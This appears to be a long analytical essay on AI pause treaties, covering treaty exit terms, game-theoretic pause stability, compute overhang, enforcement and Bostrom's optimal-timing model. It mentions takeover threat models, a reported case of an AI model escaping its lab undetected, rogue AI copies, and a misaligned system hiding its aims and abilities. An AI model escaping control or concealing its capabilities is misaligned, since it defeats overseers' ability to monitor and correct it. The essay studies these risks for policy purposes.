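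Other treaties offer little guidance on how to end a halt. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has succeeded. They mostly explain how a country can leave. America left a treaty on missile defence in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons, though many governments do not accept that it has left.

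Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. If governments can't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A country could leave with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement starting to build a huge data centre. The notice period is four months because the fastest construction of one so far took about that long.

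This is sensible, since people will probably know more about the dangers in five years than they do now. But it sets a deadline for the hardest question and leaves open what happens if nobody can answer it. A government impatient to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension, and let the limit lapse. The first minister might then get her restart without the alignment success she wanted.

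### A pause gets harder to keep as chips accumulate

Agreeing on how to end a pause won't help if the pause collapses first. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) examines how long two rival countries would have reason to keep their promises. Gan imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because 81% of its progress at first comes from what it learns from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

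Suppose that both countries pause and the follower later restarts in secret. Both countries have kept buying chips in the meantime, so the follower can now close the same gap more quickly. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Four times as much computing makes research only twice as fast, so the follower's own research capacity doubles every year:

| Months into the pause when secret work begins | Months needed to catch up | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
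|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The last column uses scores that Gan made up to represent how much a country values each result. It gets 2.5 if both countries keep the pause, before paying for monitoring, and 1 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time. If the other side does, both end up racing. Let p be the chance that the cheat is caught in time. Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating if

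2.5 ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2

so p has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

If monitors detect a secret project at a monthly rate of m, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to be 32%, m has to be about 0.383/w, so inspectors with half as much time must work twice as intensively. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a country will accept a loss of at most 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from pausing together and from racing. The monitors must therefore have at least 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months to find the project.

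The follower's catch-up time reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, each country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter the other, even though the gap between their best models has not changed.

### How seriously should anyone take month 18.9?

Gan says the date depends on inputs chosen for illustration and is not an estimate of how long a real treaty would last. Changing those inputs moves the date a lot. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. If it cost half as much, they could cooperate until at least month 31.8, near the end of the example's three-year pause. If a country needed two months to restart after discovering cheating, the date would fall to month 10.9. It would rise to month 25.5 if both countries also did the same safety research and could verify this, because a safer pause is worth more to each.

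Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even briefly, is a disaster for the leader. In the same model, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full three years, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If getting there first is all that matters, the follower gains little by cheating. The assumption makes more sense if a country could use a brief lead to sabotage its rival.

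Even before month 18.9, the agreement is not fully secure. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan supposes, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of going undetected.

Plan A's main pause would last five years. With Gan's inputs, the countries would lose their reason to cooperate before a third of that time had passed. Extending Gan's equations to the end of the pause gives a catch-up time of just over a month. For both countries to remain willing to cooperate until then, monitoring would have to cost only about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

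But computing power would grow more slowly under Plan A than in Gan's example, where it has grown about ninefold by month 18.9. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Plan A slows this growth to between about 26% and 100% a year in the late 2030s. Ninefold growth would then take roughly three to ten years, so the pause might last beyond its planned five years even without cheaper monitoring. However, Plan A also deliberately lets other countries catch up with America. Gan finds that countries have less time to respond when they are more alike, and that two equal countries might never be able to start a pause. A five-year pause therefore looks possible, but it would need limits on chips or much better monitoring than in Gan's example.

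### What if the deal breaks down?

Forethought also worries about this growth in computing power, because the resulting compute overhang could make the race after a failed pause much faster than the one the pause prevented. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway cycle of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. A cycle that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

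Whether a pause is worth the risk of a faster race later depends on how dangerous AI would be without the pause. Someone who thinks a race now has a 99% chance of killing everyone has little to lose from a faster one later, but someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably fear that a failed pause would be worse than none.

Plan A is designed so that the new computers would not outlast the deal. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could easily destroy the other's. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's computers, and both would be roughly back where they started.

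Forethought doubts that a government would destroy a rival's data centres. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could also stop a country from enforcing the deal, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. It would probably have to destroy chip factories and robots too, and by the 2030s these would be most of the economy. A president who hesitated for three days might also act too late.

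Forethought tentatively prefers to limit the number of chips and let software improve slowly instead. This would also largely keep Gan's catch-up time from shrinking, because it shrinks only as computing power grows. But better software is easier to steal than a data centre, and improving it may produce models whose reasoning people find harder to follow. Still, governments could start this way and allow more chips later, which would be much easier than allowing the chips first and then persuading everyone to destroy them.

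MIRI's draft has a milder form of the same problem. It lets existing chips keep running and companies make new ones, so a country that left the treaty could quickly begin a large training run. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild them. They chose the weaker rule because they thought governments were more likely to accept it, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to compensate.

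### Could a pause become permanent, or oppressive?

Matthew Barnett, who argued that language models had made human values easier to specify, fears that a pause could turn into a permanent ban, or that governments could maintain the pause only through oppressive enforcement.

International law partly supports him on the first point. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty ends either as its terms provide or when all its members consent. If a treaty has no terms on ending or leaving, a country has no right to leave, with some exceptions. Any single member could then keep the limit formally in force for as long as it liked.

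Finke's fixed term is a good reply to this, because governments would have to choose to continue the halt. Plan A also makes a permanent ban less likely by giving many people a reason to want a restart. And a country that badly wanted to resume could leave, as countries have left other treaties. People have kept bans on human cloning fairly easily, but few of them wanted to clone anyone, while a great many people want more capable AI. The AI Futures Project expects a complete stop to collapse within about ten years, so it would probably say that Barnett is worrying about the wrong failure.

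Neither group has shown that Barnett is wrong, though. If AI caused a disaster just before the pause, voters might never agree to end it. MIRI's conditions are vague enough for a cautious government to say every year that researchers need a little longer. Kokotajlo's team would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and he could object that some governments will never admit alignment has been solved.

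The harm from a permanent pause would depend on when it began. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. A world that stopped at Plan A's level in 2035 would have an enormous economy and AI scientists as good as the best human ones, but it would miss out on whatever only a superintelligence could provide. A world that stopped under MIRI's draft would miss out on much more, including any cures that those AI scientists would have found.

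Barnett's worry about enforcement is harder to answer, because enforcing a halt could become more intrusive over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. The ban on research is meant to keep algorithms from improving that far, but it requires governments to track what thousands of scientists are working on. If some research continued despite the ban, a government would have to choose between watching many more people and giving up the halt.

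Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny than a halt does. If a company built an aligned superintelligence now, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Governments already inspect nuclear facilities, restrict some exports and keep some nuclear research secret, and most people do not feel oppressed as a result. A treaty could define inspectors' powers narrowly, share control of the inspections among several countries, and make the inspectors' work public. Kokotajlo adds that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres, and that checking it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

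This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, since the alternative to some inspectors may be a handful of people with unlimited power. It is weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away, because they would be accepting inspectors now to prevent a danger that might never come. The reply is also stronger for a short halt than a long one. Inspectors could visit a few hundred data centres for five years without troubling most people, but over forty years chips would get cheaper and forbidden methods would probably leak.

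## Why do those who expect a rapid takeover want a halt even without a plan?

All of these plans would take years to negotiate, and some people think governments should stop AI development first and work out the rest afterwards. *What happens after we stop AI*, a post from April 2026, compares this to dealing with a kitchen fire. Someone whose kitchen is burning puts the fire out, then checks that nothing is still smouldering, looks at the damage, including anything she broke while fighting the fire, and finds out how it started. She decides whether to turn the stove on again only after that. The author appears to be David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose profile links to the newsletter that published the post.

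The author has some ideas for the time after the stop, mostly social rather than technical. The author thinks people should face up to how they came so close to destroying themselves, decide the pace and direction of AI together instead of leaving them to competition, and get better at making decisions and establishing facts as a group. The author also suggests a new bill of rights that would let people talk to a human when they deal with a large organization, appeal to a human against important decisions, avoid manipulative technology, and be paid when AI companies use their data.

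A right to talk to a human at the bank would be pleasant, but it would not make an AI takeover less likely. Better group decisions might reduce that risk, and they are close to what the second minister wants. The case for a halt does not depend on these reforms. The author leaves them for later partly because people who disagree about AI's place in society may still agree to halt its development.

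One reader replied that stopping with no plan would be bad policy, because so many people already use AI and companies have invested so much in it. The comparison with putting out a kitchen fire also omits the benefits people expect from AI, such as a cure for cancer, and the decades of inspections needed to maintain a halt.

### No later moment to stop

If AI improves slowly, people can wait until a system misbehaves, then stop and correct it. Suppose governments need six months to agree on an emergency halt. If AI systems took two years to go from matching humans to being unstoppable, governments could wait for clear evidence and still have time to act. If the systems took only two months, the halt would have to be in force already.

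The last safe model may also be hard to recognize. *Stop AI Now* compares AI developers to the driver of a train in fog, who would see a cliff too late to brake unless the train was already going very slowly.

Krueger adds that a halt may not work once a dangerous system has escaped. In a discussion of OpenAI's runaway agents, he said that the company had not known for days that its model had escaped. If copies of a rogue AI were already running elsewhere, he argued, people could not stop it from improving itself or taking over unless they found or contained every copy. A treaty signed that week would not stop the copies, because it would bind only the laboratories.

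Yudkowsky made the best-known case for stopping without a plan in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, which called for a six-month pause, because he thought that was far too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. He said he would have supported a six-month pause if six months were enough to carry out a plan for survival, but that no such plan existed.

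Yudkowsky thinks that if nobody has a plan for building a superintelligence safely, people should not build one, whereas someone who asks "pause and do what?" treats the lack of a plan as a reason to continue. Yudkowsky has since proposed using a halt for human enhancement. The argument for halting without a plan is persuasive if continuing is nearly certain to kill everyone, but if continuing is only risky, what people would lose by stopping matters too.

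### When is a halt worth its cost?

A simple model, with invented numbers, can show who should find this reply convincing. Let a future without a catastrophe be worth 1, and a catastrophe be worth 0. Let r be the amount by which a halt would cut the chance of catastrophe if people used the time well, and let q be the chance that they would. Let c be the share of the future's value that the halt would cost, for example by delaying cures. A halt is then worthwhile if

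q × r > c

Suppose a halt would reduce the future's value by 5%, and there is only a 20% chance that people would use the time well. Someone who thinks that good use of the time would cut the risk by 60 percentage points expects a halt to cut it by 12 points on average (0.2 × 0.6). That is more than the 5% loss, so she favours a halt. Someone who thinks the entire risk is 5% expects a cut of at most 1 point (0.2 × 0.05), so he opposes a halt, even though he may agree completely with her about how badly governments use their time.

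| Possible cut in risk (r) | Chance of good use needed (q), if a halt costs 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | More than 8% |
| 0.3 | More than 17% |
| 0.1 | More than 50% |
| 0.05 | No chance is high enough |

To favor a halt, the most pessimistic person needs only about a one in twelve chance that people will think of something useful, so the lack of a plan today will not trouble her much. Krueger is close to this position. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. A good plan would matter more to someone in the middle of the table, because it could raise q from 10% to 30%.

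People who argue about pausing often seem to be arguing about different things. In one discussion, a campaigner could not understand why people who had been resigned to dying were reluctant to try a pause. A critic put the risk of extinction from misaligned AI nearer 5% than 95%, and feared that heavy regulation could make permanent tyranny more likely.

The expected speed of a takeover affects r. Suppose two people agree that present methods have a 60% chance of producing a system that would take over if nobody intervened. One expects the takeover to happen within days, while the other expects it to take years and thinks there is an 80% chance that people would notice and correct the system in time. For the second person, the remaining risk is only 12%, so q × r is at most 0.024, and she would rather wait.

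The size of c, the loss from a halt, is just as disputed. A commenter on *Stop AI* thinks that a real stop would mean dismantling the whole supply chain for computing power, and worries that society might then lose the ability to make technological progress. This would make c far more than 5%. But if humanity could flourish for a billion years, a fifteen-year delay would lose almost none of that future. Someone who cares mainly about that future might put c at 0.1%, and would then favour a halt even if the entire risk were 5%. If the halt had a 1% chance of becoming a permanent ban on something essential to that future, however, c would be at least 1%, and the halt's advantage would disappear.

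### Could a halt make things worse?

The fire comparison also assumes that a halt would reduce the danger, as water puts out a fire. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Research might move to less scrupulous developers, or to armies if the rules exempted national security. A pause could also create a compute overhang. If it came too early, people might be unwilling to pause again when it would help more. If the campaign failed and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to those who had warned of one.

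Let h be the amount by which a badly used halt would raise the risk. The condition for a halt then becomes

q × r − (1 − q) × h > c

With the pessimist's numbers, the halt is worthwhile only if h is below about 9 percentage points. She can accept only a little backfiring because she expects the time to be wasted in four cases out of five.

One critic of Bostrom's list replied that most of it describes failed pauses. In a successful pause, the critic said, people would also stop improving chips and algorithms, and they would lift the pause only when the world agreed. This fairly describes what supporters want, but a government deciding whether to try for a halt can't guarantee a successful one, so it also has to consider the ways it could fail.

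Bostrom worries less about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no inspectors and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads currently last only a few months, so such a pause would be short.

### What if people waste all of the time?

If q is zero, q × r is zero too, and a halt with any downside is a mistake, however dangerous AI is. So the reply that people can sort things out later works only if they have some chance of doing so. The post that makes the fire comparison says they do, but gives little support for this.

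Someone could want a halt even without a plan because they value the extra years of life it would bring. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a superintelligence will kill everyone as soon as somebody launches it. A fifteen-year halt that achieved nothing else would give an expected gain of nine years to anyone who would otherwise have survived that long. If the chance is 5%, the expected gain is only nine months. A parent with a newborn might care a great deal about the extra time, even if she had no hope that anyone would solve alignment.

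But the same delay would deprive people of whatever a good superintelligence would have done for them, which is mostly what Bostrom's paper is about. He thinks building a superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

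He counts only the interests of people who are alive now, and leaves out stranger considerations such as whether we live in a simulation. In his first model, people have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which would mean living about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the chance of failure is x, launching now raises life expectancy if

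(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. A 60% risk of death would leave an expected 560 years, so a wasted halt would be far worse than launching. But the result depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. If success gave people only 60 years, instead of the 40 they would have without launching, a 60% risk would leave them an expected 24 years, and even a wasted halt would be better than launching. The highest acceptable risk would then be 33%.

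### How long would Bostrom wait?

Waiting is more attractive if researchers make AI safer in the meantime. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, and that people keep dying at the usual rate until the launch. Let p be the risk today, s the rate at which it falls, m₀ the present death rate, and m₁ the death rate after success. The best time to wait is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

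or zero if this is negative. Here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Some of his results are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
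| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research is neither very fast nor very slow. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die during a wait that achieves little.

The table supports a halt more than Bostrom's reputation for wanting to hurry might suggest. By its figures, someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects it to fall by a tenth each year should wait more than nine years, even though she gives no weight to future generations. But she needs a reason to expect that progress. "Pause and do what?" is a good question in Bostrom's model too, because every answer in the top row, where research achieves nothing, is to launch now.

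The best delay for each person also depends on their age. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay by this formula is about 6 years for a farmer with 25 years left to live, almost 13 years for his daughter, who has 60 left, and about 4 months for his mother, who has 10. Bostrom also thinks that sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would favor launching sooner.

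Some of the answers depend heavily on how much people value distant years. With a risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best choice in the model is to wait 29 years, because most of the 1,400 years no longer count for much. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. Nobody knows these inputs well enough to rely on the output.

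Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before developers have a system they could launch from the time after. He expects a burst of safety progress once they have it, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. In one version, where such a system is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to pause for about 1.3 years once the system exists. If people could also speed up the first five years, the best plan would be to do so and then pause.

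He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The proposal is close to the conditional pause and has the same weakness. His model assumes that developers can have the finished system in the laboratory without its taking over. Many people who want to stop now expect that it would take over, so they see finishing the system as the dangerous step.

### Whose lives count, and who decides?

Bostrom's critics mostly object to what he includes in his analysis. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom considers only people alive today, although Bostrom's own earlier work did much to persuade people to care about the far future. Bostrom says that he has left future generations for another paper and that his analysis does not support any particular policy. Haggstrom thinks these caveats let Bostrom argue for rushing ahead without taking responsibility for the argument.

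One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies its reasoning to a medieval king who is offered a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone alive 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all. By that reasoning, he should have accepted on everyone's behalf, because 5% of 1,400 is 70 years, more than they could otherwise expect to live. We would then almost certainly not exist. Most people would think he had done something terrible, both to his subjects and to the later generations who would never be born.

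Other readers defend Bostrom's focus, arguing that people spend far more on themselves and their families than on distant descendants. One cites a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. This is good evidence that people care less about future generations than about the living, but it falls well short of supporting Bostrom's model, which gives future generations no weight at all.

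Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argues that even living people want things the model leaves out. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for family can favor either waiting or hurrying, since a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they want to hurry for hers. He accepts that he has not dealt with people's wish for the world to continue, and says he would not endorse this way of counting as the whole truth.

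Another problem with the surgery comparison is that a patient can refuse an operation. Haggstrom thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would not say 95%, or even 1%, but would think you had lost your mind. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom replies that one can work out what is in a patient's interests and still leave the decision to the patient. That is reasonable, but nobody has arranged for the public to decide whether to launch a superintelligence.

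People who count future generations can also accept some risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. In this model, people should launch once another year of safety work would remove no more risk than another year of waiting adds. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. But people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk, so making AI safer may lead them to launch sooner. A halt that bound everyone would prevent them from launching while it lasted.

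### How fast could AI improve?

Much of this depends on whether AI could speed up its own development enough to leave no time for correction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the best recent attempt to measure this, examines when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or computing power for training.

They use elasticities, which measure how much one thing changes, in percentage terms, when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI models more capable, which helps with the search. Let a be the elasticity for the first effect. Let b be the elasticity of capability with respect to better algorithms, and d the elasticity of research output with respect to capability. Progress accelerates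 by itself if

a + b × d > 1

With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.6 for d, the total is 0.8, so progress would gradually slow down unless people kept adding researchers or computers. If AI became twice as useful in research, d would be 1.2 and the total 1.1, and each improvement would bring the next one sooner. A fairly modest change in how useful AI is to researchers could therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

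Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From what AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% a point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15%.

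This is evidence against the idea that a runaway acceleration has already begun. It is much weaker evidence about next year, because Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and they call the calculation rough. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. AI may still be improving quickly without one. By one measure they give, better algorithms cut the training needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 in seven years.

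Several things could prevent an acceleration or end it early. AI agents may lack the judgement to choose good experiments, in which case research would have to wait for humans. Experiments need computing power, and better ideas do not provide it. Training may run short of good data. Because of these limits, Cunningham and colleagues reject the old assumption that a machine able to design better machines must cause an intelligence explosion. Even research done entirely by AI could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the researchers' ability.

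An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could become extremely good at making training more efficient without becoming much better at persuading people, running factories or fighting wars. A takeover would need some of those abilities, so it could be slower than the improvement in AI research. But this would help people little if the systems could already do enough damage when the acceleration began.

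Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Someone hoping to stop later could use these measurements as a warning. If the 9% figure rose towards 15%, governments would have a reason to act before anything went wrong. But the figure is very uncertain, and they might have only months to act.

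The warning would also depend on models showing what they can do. Haggstrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its aims and its intelligence. If so, the published figures could stay below the threshold while the danger grew, and people who had planned to stop at that point would carry on.
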